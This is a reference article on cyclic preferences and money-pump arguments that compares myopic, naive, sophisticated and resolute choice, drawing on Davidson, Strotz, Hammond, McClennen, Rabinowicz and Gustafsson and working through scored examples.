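# Resolute, sophisticated and myopic choice as responses to cyclic preferences

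## Cyclic preferences and choosing in sequence

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such an agent may accept a series of trades, each of which it welcomes, and end up with the option it started with and less money. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s over what follows from this. Many hold that the preferences are irrational and that the agent ought to change them. Others reply that the problem is how the agent chooses, and that an agent that looks ahead, or makes a plan and sticks to it, can keep all three preferences without losing money.

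An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if it would choose X over Y and is not indifferent between them. The relation is asymmetric, so an agent with X ≻ Y does not also have Y ≻ X, and it compares only two options at a time. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, reads X ≻ Y as a judgment about a hypothetical choice between just those two, in which X would be worth choosing and Y would not. On this reading, X ≻ Y does not settle what the agent should do when a third option is available.

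Strict preference is transitive if X ≻ Z whenever X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. An agent with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A violates transitivity, because the first two preferences require A ≻ C. An agent can also violate transitivity without having a cycle, for instance by preferring A to B and B to C but being indifferent between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) accordingly lists the absence of cycles as a weaker condition than transitivity.

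If an agent can compare any two of a finite set of options, and its comparisons (ties included) are transitive, each option can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. No such numbers exist for a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of such numbers, so cyclic preferences are inconsistent with it even when no risk is involved.

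### How a sensible agent comes to have a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when they cannot taste a difference, they prefer less sugar, to limit their intake. So they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because they have a sweet tooth.

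An older puzzle about coffee shows where the cycle in Gustafsson's example comes from. It has a thousand cups, containing from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. That drinker's indifference is not transitive, but their strict preferences do not form a cycle. Gustafsson's drinker also cares about sugar intake, which breaks each tie in the same direction. Together with the preference based on taste between the first and last cups, these strict preferences form a cycle.

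Cycles can arise even without any limit on perception, from counting respects. Suppose someone compares jobs in Leeds, York and Hull and prefers whichever job is better in more respects. From best to worst, the jobs rank Leeds, York, Hull on pay; York, Hull, Leeds on interest; and Hull, Leeds, York on hours. Leeds beats York on pay and hours, York beats Hull on pay and interest, and Hull beats Leeds on interest and hours. This has the same structure as Condorcet's paradox about majority voting, with respects in place of voters. The majorities can also be large. Rabinowicz constructs a cycle of a hundred options compared in a hundred respects, in which each option loses to the next by ninety-nine respects to one.

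Counting respects is a crude method because it ignores how much better one option is than another. Rabinowicz takes a case from George Schumm that relies on a much milder principle, which is to prefer an option that is better in one respect and no worse in any other. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, and the buyer finds their green balls equally nice, and their blue balls too. Likewise, box 2 beats box 3 on green alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue alone. This is possible only if some differences in shade are too small to notice individually but noticeable when they add up.

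The pattern that matters most below combines a strong aim, for which small differences don't count, with a weaker aim that breaks ties. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats two applicants as equally bright unless their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and chooses the more experienced of two equally bright applicants. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124 and have six, four and two years' experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because the third scores four points higher. Tversky called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. The criteria apply in a fixed order, like letters in a dictionary, and a difference on the first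 counts only above a threshold. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, later built a general model of boundedly rational choice on this idea.

If a measurement is noisy, there is a case for a rule that ignores gaps that may be only noise. The cycle can also arise when the strong aim does not have absolute priority. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people cross to save time, where one more crossing never does visible damage but a great many ruin the grass. Someone who values both time and the lawn may prefer each extra crossing to stopping and still prefer no crossings to very many. They can even accept some visible damage in return for time saved, as long as at some point the time saved no longer makes up for the damage.

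Tversky then looked for the pattern in actual choices. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the chances as sectors on a disc so that payoffs would be easier to compare than odds. From 18 Harvard undergraduates he picked the eight whose preliminary choices fitted the pattern, and each of them chose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight had intransitive majority choices, tending to take the larger payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between distant ones. For five of them, the intransitivity was statistically significant. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

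Tversky selected his participants, so his result does not show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it did. Even the narrower finding is disputed. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined his data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference. The philosophical question remains whether or not they are right, because it requires only a reasonable-looking rule that would produce a cycle in someone who followed it.

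Some philosophers deny that any such rule could express real preferences. Donald Davidson compared preference with length. He thought that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and that the same was true of "preferred to". John Broome argued that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), however, holds that rationality demands transitivity only in some cases. Anyone who accepts Davidson's or Broome's view can reject cycles without considering trades. The argument from trades is meant for people who accept neither view, since it appeals only to what the agent itself counts as a loss.

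### An example with scores

The following example is original to this reference, and later sections use it again. An agent has a main aim and a weak aim, and each option has a score on both. The options are A (10, 0), C (9, 1) and B (8, 2), with the main score first. The agent compares two options by a rule like Tversky's. If their main scores differ by more than 1.5, the main aim decides. Otherwise the weak aim decides, unless the weak scores tie, in which case the main aim decides.

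A fourth option, A−, is A less a small payment, and scores (9.9, 0). The rule gives these results:

| Pair | Gap in main scores | What decides | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | main aim | A ≻ B |
| B and C | 1.0 | weak aim (2 against 1) | B ≻ C |
| C and A | 1.0 | weak aim (1 against 0) | C ≻ A |
| A and A− | 0.1 | main aim, after a tie at 0 | A ≻ A− |
| A− and B | 1.9 | main aim | A− ≻ B |
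| C and A− | 0.9 | weak aim (1 against 0) | C ≻ A− |

The first three rows form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Two of its three links, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, rest on the weak aim. A preference of that sort, which rests on an aim that counts for little and gives way when a stronger aim is clearly at stake, is here a weak preference. (Logicians use the same phrase for something else, the relation "at least as good as".)

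The tie-breaking clause is also needed, because without it the agent would be indifferent between A and A−, and ending up with A− would be no loss by its own standards. With it, the agent prefers not to pay, but would still pay to have A rather than B. The same holds for any payment below 0.5 on the main score, because the gap between the reduced A and B then stays above 1.5.

### Four ways of choosing in sequence

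Cyclic preferences can cause trouble even when there is only one choice to make. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, imagines a student who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics, and who must pick one as a major. Exploiting the student would require a sequence of choices, but even in this single choice, a student who insists on a subject that no other subject beats will not find one. Sandmann suggests that such a cycle may be a sign of indecision as well as of irrationality.

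Suppose that the agent in the example holds A. Someone will offer to swap it for C and, if the agent accepts, will then offer to swap C for B. The agent knows this beforehand. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree that branches at each choice node, where the agent must choose. Trees may also have chance nodes, where events determine the next branch, but this one has none. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent may reach. Here the agent can plan to keep A, to take C and keep it, or to take C and then swap it for B. A policy is a standing rule that determines what to choose across many such problems.

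A myopic agent makes each choice as if it were the only one. It swaps A for C, because C ≻ A, and then swaps C for B, because B ≻ C. It ends with B, although it prefers A to B and could have kept A.

A naive agent looks at the whole decision tree, picks the best available plan and starts on it without asking whether it will later depart from the plan. Suppose it judges that it should aim for C. It accepts the first swap as planned, but then faces a choice between C and B, and takes B.

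Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. The usual method is backward induction, which solves the last choice node first and works back to the first. An agent holding C would take B, so accepting the first offer, C, would lead to B. Since A ≻ B, the sophisticated agent keeps A.

In resolute choice, the agent adopts a plan and follows it, even at nodes where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. A resolute agent that plans to end with C accepts the first offer and declines the second. Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

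The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats naive and myopic choice as a single approach, and in many problems they lead to the same choices. With cyclic preferences it is better to distinguish them, as Gustafsson does, because a myopic agent needs only its preferences between pairs of options. Naive and resolute agents must first decide which of A, B and C to aim for. They can do this only if the cycle is benign rather than vicious, meaning that some option is still worth choosing from all three.

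At the second node, A is no longer available and the agent must choose between B and C. According to the principle of separability, what is rational at a node depends only on what can still be reached from it. An agent with B ≻ C should therefore take B, regardless of its earlier plan or the lost chance of A. The sophisticated agent relies on this principle when it predicts its own behaviour. The resolute agent, unlike the others, follows its earlier plan and takes C, so defenders of resolute choice must either reject separability or explain how adopting a plan changes what the agent now prefers.

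These ways of choosing were first studied in cases where preferences change over time. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews that literature using Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict. This person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to go on. The myopic chooser becomes an addict, the sophisticated one never starts, and the resolute one starts and then stops. An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, keeps the same preferences throughout. It prefers B to C both before the first offer and at the second, and only the set of available options shrinks, so its conflict is harder to attribute to a later self with different tastes.

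The agent pays nothing in the two-offer tree. If a third offer lets it trade B for A−, the myopic agent will accept that too, since A− ≻ B. It then holds A− when it could have kept A, so the series of offers is a money pump. Must the agent give up one of its three preferences to avoid this, or is it enough to choose differently over time?

Giving up a preference has its own disadvantages. Suppose the agent drops its threshold and counts each point on the weak aim as worth a fixed number w of points on the main aim. The totals become 10 for A, 9 + w for C and 8 + 2w for B. If w is less than 1, the order is A, C, B, which reverses both preferences that rested on the weak aim. If w is more than 1, the order is B, C, A, and the agent now prefers B to A despite the gap of two points on its main aim. If w is exactly 1, it is indifferent between all three. No fixed rate of exchange between the aims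 produces an order that reverses only one of the two preferences based on the weak aim, such as A ≻ B ≻ C. If the agent could deal with the cycle by changing only how it chooses over time, it could keep using the weak aim to decide close comparisons and the main aim to decide those with large gaps.

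## 1955 to 1986: the first money pump and the reply from foresight

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced the first money pump as an illustration in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, where they wanted to state formal conditions that any rational set of preferences must meet, whatever the person values. One condition was that strict preference be transitive. As a hard case for it, they described a Mr. S., whom a cynical department head offers three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each time the prestige of the higher rank outweighs $500 of salary. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs rank.

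Davidson and his co-authors allowed that each of these three judgments might rest on good reasons, but they objected to the set as a whole. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another.

They then added a story to make this obvious, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. is about to become an assistant professor. The department head notes that Mr. S. would rather be an associate professor and gives him that post for $25. Mr. S. then pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head now realises that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange that too. If Mr. S. pays another $25, he has the job he started with and is $75 poorer.

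The scene adds to the main argument because it still works if that argument fails. Rabinowicz allows that the cycle may be benign, in which case Mr. S. can choose rationally among all three jobs. But the department head offers him a choice between only two at a time, and his preference between those two is enough to settle it.

In a 2013 article, Gustafsson argued that the series of offers was unnecessary because the department head could offer all three jobs at once, and Mr. S. would have to take one while preferring another. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, replied that if Mr. S. chooses only once, taking a job makes it the one he most prefers, so a cycle can appear only over several choices. This reply assumes that preferences consist only in choices. Davidson and colleagues found it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition and choices as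 evidence of it. On that view, Mr. S. can have all three preferences before anyone offers him anything.

They treated preferences as dispositions because, if each choice simply were a preference, one could always suppose that Mr. S. had a sensible ranking at every moment and changed it between offers. On the dispositional view, his trades are evidence of a cycle unless he changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after the second trade. A money pump therefore requires an agent whose preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last.

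### The same offers with scores

The three jobs have the same structure as the example with scores. Salary is the main aim and rank is the weak aim. The assistant professorship corresponds to A, the associate professorship to C and the full professorship to B. Mr. S. also trades in the same order: A for C, C for B, and B for A−. The only difference is that he pays at every trade, while the agent in the example pays only at the end.

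The decision tree has three choice nodes. The agent can keep A or trade it for C at node 1, keep C or trade it for B at node 2, and keep B or trade it for A− at node 3. Refusing any offer ends the series.

A myopic agent accepts all three offers, because each time it prefers the new option to the one it holds. Its scores go from (10, 0) to (9, 1), (8, 2) and finally (9.9, 0), so it has lost 0.1 on its main aim and gained nothing on the other. Disliking payments would not be enough to protect it. As Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, anyone who strictly prefers X to Y should be willing to give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead of Y, and the exploiter can set the charge below that amount.

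A naive agent's choices depend on which outcome it aims for, so it needs a rule for choosing from A, A−, B and C together. No option beats all the others, so the rule cannot require that. Gustafsson considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. The rule permits A, B and C.

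Suppose the naive agent aims for B. It makes the first two trades and reaches node 3, where only B and A− remain. Because A is no longer available, nothing excludes A−, and the agent prefers A− to B, so it pays to trade B for A−. A naive agent that aims for A keeps it by refusing the first offer, which ends the series. One that aims for C may stop at node 2, but it may also reconsider there, since the rule permits C, B and A−, and continue towards B. The naive agent never ends with B, because it would have to refuse A− at node 3.

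### Strotz and Hammond on tastes that change

At about the same time, the economist Strotz (1956) took up the same failure in a different setting. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, he asked whether someone who draws up the best plan for spending over the coming years will follow it when free to reconsider. He found that in general they will not, even if everything turns out as they expected. This happens when the weight people give a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. His example was champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the date approaches, but if its weight depends on how far off the day is, that weight will probably rise.

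Suppose that a person gives a pleasure full weight today, a weight of 0.5 if it is one day away and 0.45 if it is two days away. They can have a pleasure worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 12 the day after. Today these count for 5 and 5.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. Tomorrow they will count for 10 and 6, so the person will abandon the plan. If each day of delay instead multiplied the weight by 0.9, the two pleasures would count for 9 and 9.72 today and 10 and 10.8 tomorrow, so the plan would hold. Strotz proved that a plan is safe from such revision if and only if the weight at a distance of t periods is kᵗ for some constant k.

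The naive chooser, whom Strotz called a spendthrift, does not notice the conflict. A person who does notice it has two remedies.

Precommitment binds one's later self from outside, by removing options or penalizing them. Strotz's epigraph comes from the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks to be tied up, and to have the ropes tightened if he begs for release. Strotz's modern examples included insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, and joining the army. He had his own salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought precommitment would be the better remedy in a world of certainty. In his view, people do not use it more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and because they will pay to keep their options open.

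In consistent planning, a person discards every plan that they will not carry through and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The earlier self leaves the later self free to choose and treats that self's behaviour as a further limit on what is possible, alongside the budget.

Precommitment is less useful to an agent with cyclic preferences than to Strotz's consumer. The consumer knows which plan is best by today's standards and lacks only a way to enforce it. If the agent in the example could sign a contract before the first offer that fixed which trades it would make, it would be choosing among A, B, C and A− all at once, and it would prefer another option to whichever one it considered. If the cycle is vicious, the agent has no rational way to decide which contract to sign.

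Peter Hammond's 1976 paper extended Strotz's analysis beyond consumer spending. As Lotito explains, Hammond described the problem using decision trees of any shape, so the analysis applied whenever preferences reversed between nodes, whatever the cause. Hammond also gave consistent planning its present name, sophisticated choice.

Hammond also found a problem with sophisticated choice, which it shares with naive choice. His abstract, included in the University of Warwick's list of his papers, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, describes both kinds of agent as likely to be "incoherent", meaning that no preference relation fits their choices. In his example, a potential addict who can only take a drug for a while or never start takes it for a while. If addiction is also possible, the sophisticated chooser never starts. Adding an option that the person does not take has reversed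 their choice between the other two. Hammond found that, under special assumptions, this incoherence disappears exactly when naive and sophisticated choice coincide.

Changing tastes can also expose a consumer to a money pump. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, showed that a consumer in a market setting avoids this danger if naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan and a single, unchanging utility function accounts for it. An agent with cyclic preferences cannot avoid the pump this way, because no utility function can represent a cycle.

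### Schick's reply

Frederic Schick applied foresight to the money pump in a 1986 article, *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*. He argued that a person who sees where the offers are leading may well refuse one and so stop the pump. Rabinowicz quotes his remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". Piper reads Schick differently, as advising Mr. S. to look back over his trades, notice the pattern and stop trading. But an agent that only looks back may notice the pattern too late, after it has paid. It would also have to let past trades affect its choice between the remaining options, which violates separability. An agent that looks ahead can refuse in time, and needs to consider only the options it can still reach.

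Schick's reply matters because the 1955 story depends on Mr. S. not knowing, when he pays for the second job, that a third offer is coming. Rabinowicz points out that there is nothing puzzling about losing money to someone who knows more. A perfectly rational person may sell a painting cheaply to a dealer who has recognised the artist, and the sale reveals no fault in the seller's preferences. A loss counts against the preferences themselves only if the agent can foresee it from the information it has. So a fair pump must let the agent know everything the exploiter knows, including the exploiter's plan. Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, accepts the same condition.

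With the whole series known, backward induction gives an exact answer:

| Node | Refusing leaves the agent with | Accepting leads in the end to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A− | accept, since A− ≻ B |
| 2 | C | A− | refuse, since C ≻ A− |
| 1 | A | C | accept, since C ≻ A |

The sophisticated agent trades A for C and stops. It has paid nothing and prefers C to A, although it still has all three cyclic preferences. In the earlier tree with only two offers, the same agent kept A because accepting C would have led it on to B. Now trading C for B would lead to A−, which the agent likes less than C, so it can rely on itself to stop at C. The offer of A− for B changes what the agent does even though the agent never takes it, just as an option never taken affected the choice of Hammond's addict.

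A well-known difficulty with backward induction is that the agent must trust its own future rationality even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz replies that the three-offer pump is too short for this to matter. Only node 3 requires an earlier mistake to reach, and the agent has no later choices to predict there. In longer pumps, he suggests, an agent confident in its method could treat a few past errors as isolated slips.

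McClennen argued in his 1990 book that sophisticated agents escape the pump. Rabinowicz found some minor mistakes in that argument and gave a general version. His version covers cycles of any length, any fixed number of rounds and a charge at every trade, as long as a refusal ends the series. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts where the later trades will take it if it accepts the first offer. It can keep what it has by refusing, so it accepts only if it prefers the predicted outcome. It therefore either keeps its starting option or ends with something it likes better.

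Rabinowicz also shows that the agent stops before it completes a round. Suppose that in the three-option cycle, with a charge for each trade, the agent expected to finish with C after four trades. It would already have held C after the first trade, and could have kept it by refusing the next offer, paying once instead of four times. An agent that dislikes paying would have refused. The same reasoning applies to any option the agent expects to finish with after a full round or more, because it would have held that option during the first round after fewer payments.

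The proof relies on the agent being able to end the series by refusing a trade, and Rabinowicz himself later devised a pump that lacks this option and does exploit sophisticated agents. The guarantee also does not cover how the outcome compares with the others in the tree. The agent could plan to trade twice and then keep B, which it prefers to C. The sophisticated agent rules this plan out for the reason Strotz gave, which is that it would not carry the plan out. Once it held B, it would trade B for A−. McClennen's alternative, resolute choice, was to adopt such a plan and keep to it at the last node.

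## 1990: McClennen's theory of resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argued that an agent can adopt a plan and let that plan guide its later choices, rather than treating those choices as fixed, as a sophisticated agent does. The book's subject was the two principles on which expected utility theory rests, and cyclic preferences were only part of that subject.

The ordering principle requires an agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of its options and to choose one that no other option outranks. In the chapter *Introduction and sketch of the main argument*, McClennen points out that the principle also tacitly requires the ranking to be context-free. The independence principle requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

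The chapter *Pragmatic arguments* examines one of the two defences of these principles that McClennen thought substantial. It holds that agents who violate them will sometimes do worse, by their own standards, than they could have done. The money pump is one such argument. McClennen replied that such losses come from choosing myopically, and that a resolute agent avoids them. In *Connections*, McClennen describes resolute choice only as a defensible solution to a specific problem, which faces agents whose evaluations do not fit expected utility theory and who may therefore later depart from their plans.

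### Four conditions on choosing over time

Hammond had argued that anyone who values acts only for their consequences must accept two principles, ordering and independence. McClennen split this idea into four conditions. As Lotito explains, the conditions together entail both principles, so an agent with cyclic preferences must break at least one of the conditions in some decision problem.

*Simple reduction* applies to problems in which the agent makes only one choice and chance determines everything else. It requires the agent to rank plans the same way it ranks the outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that they lead to.

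*Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence*, or coincidence for short, extends this to problems with several choices. It requires the agent to accept the same plans whether a mechanism would carry out every step of the chosen plan (the normal form of the problem) or the agent must take each step itself (the extensive form). Simple reduction and coincidence together mean that the agent judges every plan by its outcome alone.

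*Dynamic consistency* requires that, at any later node, the agent accept exactly those ways of continuing that belong to plans it accepted at the start. The condition allows the agent to change its mind when it learns something new.

*Separability* requires the agent to accept, at any node, exactly what it would accept if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no past.

An agent with stable preferences that fit expected utility theory can meet all four conditions, because the option it ranks highest at the start is still the highest when fewer options remain. Cyclic preferences can make this impossible. In the two-offer tree, the agent holds A, can swap it for C and can then swap C for B. If it would pick C when choosing among all three at once, coincidence requires it to plan to take C and keep it. Separability requires it to take B at the second node, since B ≻ C. Dynamic consistency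 requires its choice at that node to match its plan, so it cannot meet all three requirements.

| Way of choosing | What the agent does | Ends with | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to keep C, then swaps it for B | B | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | foresees the second swap and refuses the first | A | coincidence |
| Resolute | takes C and declines B | C | separability |

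Lotito assigns the conditions in this way for an agent that violates independence. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), does the same for an agent that prefers one option when three are available and another when only two are left. At one point Lotito writes that the sophisticated agent violates "reduction". This is consistent with the table, because an agent that gives up coincidence still satisfies simple reduction but no longer judges every plan by its outcome alone.

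McClennen's myopic chooser adopts a plan and later abandons it, so it corresponds to the naive agent in the table. Verbeek reports that David Gauthier doubted whether myopia was a way of planning.

Not every aim produces a conflict, either. If the agent would pick B from all three options, the naive agent would reach B as planned and violate none of the conditions. The sophisticated agent would still keep A and so violate coincidence.

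### The pragmatic case for resolve

Under McClennen's strict test for practical failure, an agent fails if it chooses a plan when another available plan would have turned out better whatever happened. Lotito works through McClennen's example, which uses gambles from Kahneman and Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 66% chance of nothing mixed in.

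The agent can enter a lottery that gives it a 34% chance to choose between a certain $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. Or it can take a fixed gamble with a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. It slightly prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to the fixed gamble.

The naive agent enters the lottery planning to try for the $2,500, but if it gets to choose, it takes the certain $2,400. It therefore has a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise gets nothing. The fixed gamble would have paid a dollar more in either case. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the fixed gamble. The resolute agent enters the lottery and sticks to its plan, which gives it the option it wanted most, a 33% chance of $2,500.

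Sophisticated and resolute agents both avoid the certain loss here. McClennen concluded more generally in *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* that an agent who violates the two principles need not end up with a plan that is worse whatever happens, although one who also chooses myopically can typically be led to such a plan.

The case for resolute over sophisticated choice depends on what sophisticated agents must give up to carry out their plans. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen describes an entrepreneur who sells services to a sophisticated agent for a modest fee. In the lottery example, the entrepreneur might promise to hold the agent to the riskier choice. If the fee is small enough, the agent will pay it, because it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500, less the fee, to the fixed gamble. A resolute agent gets the same chance without paying. Similarly, a resolute Odysseus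 could have stayed at the helm instead of having himself tied to the mast, as Strotz's Odysseus did. McClennen concluded that resolute agents avoid practical failure whenever sophisticated ones do, and at less expense.

An agent with cyclic preferences may pay such a fee too. Suppose the agent from the example with scores holds C, at (9, 1), and knows that it can trade C for B and then B for A−. If it is sophisticated, it keeps C, because taking B would lead to A−. Now someone offers to withdraw A− for 0.05 on the main score. If the agent accepts, it will trade C for B and end with (7.95, 2). It prefers this to C, because the gap of 1.05 on the main aim is below the threshold and (7.95, 2) is better on the weak aim, so it pays the fee. A resolute agent that plans to stop at B trades C for B, declines A− and keeps the 0.05.

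This shows that being resolute can be cheaper. It is harder to show that an agent with cyclic preferences always does at least as well by being resolute. In the full three-offer pump, the sophisticated agent ends with C. A resolute agent that aims for B gets something it prefers to C, but one that aims for A gets something it likes less than C. Because the preferences are cyclic, they give no overall ranking of these results. A resolute agent can claim only that it got something worth choosing from the whole set.

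Following David Velleman, Verbeek raises a more basic doubt about arguing from success. Success may be the right test for an action or a plan, but using it to decide between ways of choosing already assumes a standard of rational choice, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Verbeek concludes that myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice can each be acceptable in some circumstances. Velleman's doubt applies to the money pump as much as to McClennen's reply, however, since the money pump argument also uses lack of success as proof of irrationality.

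### How adopting a plan affects later choices

Suppose that the agent in the three-offer pump plans to end with B. It must make two trades and then refuse A−, although A− ≻ B. On McClennen's account, as Rabinowicz presents it, the agent's commitment to the plan changes its evaluations. Before the first trade, it would have judged only A− worth choosing from A− and B, but by the time it has made two trades, it judges only B worth choosing. This change explains how it can follow the plan without being tempted to abandon it.

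In Lotito's slightly different summary, the resolute agent treats its first evaluation as settling its later ones, and deliberately makes a choice that it "disprefers". Whether such an agent acts against its own preferences became a central dispute after 2022.

Lotito considers McClennen's theory substantially equivalent to one that Mark Machina published in 1989 for choices under risk. Machina held that when an agent has run a risk and the bad outcome has not occurred, the risk still counts in evaluating the remaining options. In a cycle, options that the agent has passed up can count in the same way. When the agent compares B with A−, it can no longer have A, but it can still count against A− the fact that A− was not worth choosing when A was available.

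Gregory Kavka had published a harder test of this idea in 1983. As Somers (2010) quotes it in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire will pay a million dollars to someone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes the drinker painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. The money depends only on the intention and arrives in the morning, hours before the toxin is to be drunk. Kavka did not allow tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for failing to drink.

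By the afternoon, the person either has the money or does not, and drinking the toxin will not change that. Drinking is therefore worse, judging by what can still happen. A sophisticated agent knows this at midnight, so it is sure that it will not drink, cannot sincerely intend to, and gets nothing. The resolute agent forms the intention, collects the money and drinks. A million dollars and a day of illness is much better than nothing. Getting the money without drinking would be better still, but nobody can plan to do that and also intend to drink.

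Kavka concluded that people cannot intend to do something just because the intention would benefit them, since an intention must be based on reasons for the act itself. McClennen held that a resolute agent can form such an intention and carry it out.

Resolute choice requires less of an agent in the money pump than in the toxin puzzle. An agent that refuses A− to keep B is following its original evaluation of the whole set of options, in which B was worth choosing and A− was not. An agent that drinks the toxin has no such evaluation to follow, because even at midnight it would rather be paid and not drink than be paid and drink. So someone may think it irrational to drink the toxin but rational to keep B.

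McClennen's later defence of resolve also fits the money pump better than the toxin puzzle. As Piper describes it in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, planning saves scarce resources that the agent values both when it plans and when it acts. Keeping a resolution is justified if the earlier and later selves both see a disadvantage in breaking it, or if both would rather keep it than conflict with each other. An agent that loses money by breaking its plans can see that loss at every stage. In the toxin puzzle, the money is already in the bank by the afternoon, so it is hard to see what the later self would lose by not drinking the toxin.

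Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), introduces the worry that commitment is either redundant or irrational. It is redundant if the agent has committed itself to the best option, which it would choose anyway, and irrational if the agent has committed itself to a worse one. This assumes that there is a best option. In a cycle, for every option there is another that the agent prefers, so a resolute agent needs some other standard for deciding what to aim for.

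### Choosing from the whole cycle

As Rabinowicz interprets preference, the cycle determines only which option is worth choosing from each pair. To conclude that no option is worth choosing when all three are available, one must add the rule Davidson and his co-authors used in 1955, that an option is worth choosing only if no available option is preferred to it.

Without that rule, some cycles may be benign, plausibly including the cycle of jobs in Leeds, York and Hull. Each job is preferred to one of the others and less preferred than the third, and many people would regard all three as equally worth choosing.

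Howard Sobel proposed an account on which every preference cycle is benign. On this account, a preference between two options reflects how welcome each would be on the supposition that one of the two will come about. The supposition changes from pair to pair, so preferences among three options may form a cycle. But if the agent supposes that one of the three will come about, it can rank them all by how welcome each would be on that single supposition.

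McClennen assumed that some option is always worth choosing. Rabinowicz allows for vicious cycles, which leave a resolute agent with no justified plan to adopt. A sophisticated agent copes better with a vicious cycle in the three-offer pump, since backward induction requires it to compare only two outcomes at a time.

For a benign cycle, the agent still needs a rule that picks out the options worth choosing. The one that Gustafsson applied to the naive agent in *Money-Pump Arguments* is the uncovered-choice rule, which the political theorist Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990. It excludes an option only if some rival covers it, that is, beats both the option and everything the option beats. With the preferences from the example with scores, the rule works out as follows:

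| Option | Beats | Loses to | Does any option cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and A− | C | No: C does not beat B |
| B | C | A and A− | No: neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A and A− | B | No: B beats neither A nor A− |
| A− | B | A and C | Yes: A beats both A− and B |

The rule excludes only A−, so a resolute agent may aim for A, B or C. Whichever it picks, it will not end up paying for A unless it reapplies the rule at the last node, as the naive agent did.

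Whether a resolute agent avoids paying for A depends as much on its choice rule as on its resolve. Schwartz had proposed a different rule in 1970, which permits an agent to choose any option from a smallest group that no outside option beats. In this case the smallest such group contains all four options. If it includes B, it must include A and A−, which both beat B. If it includes A, it must include C, and therefore B. So the 1970 rule permits A−, as Gustafsson notes, and a resolute agent that followed it could plan to pay for A and carry out the plan. Rabinowicz avoids this difficulty by assuming that A− is not worth choosing while A is available. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the agent being resolute.

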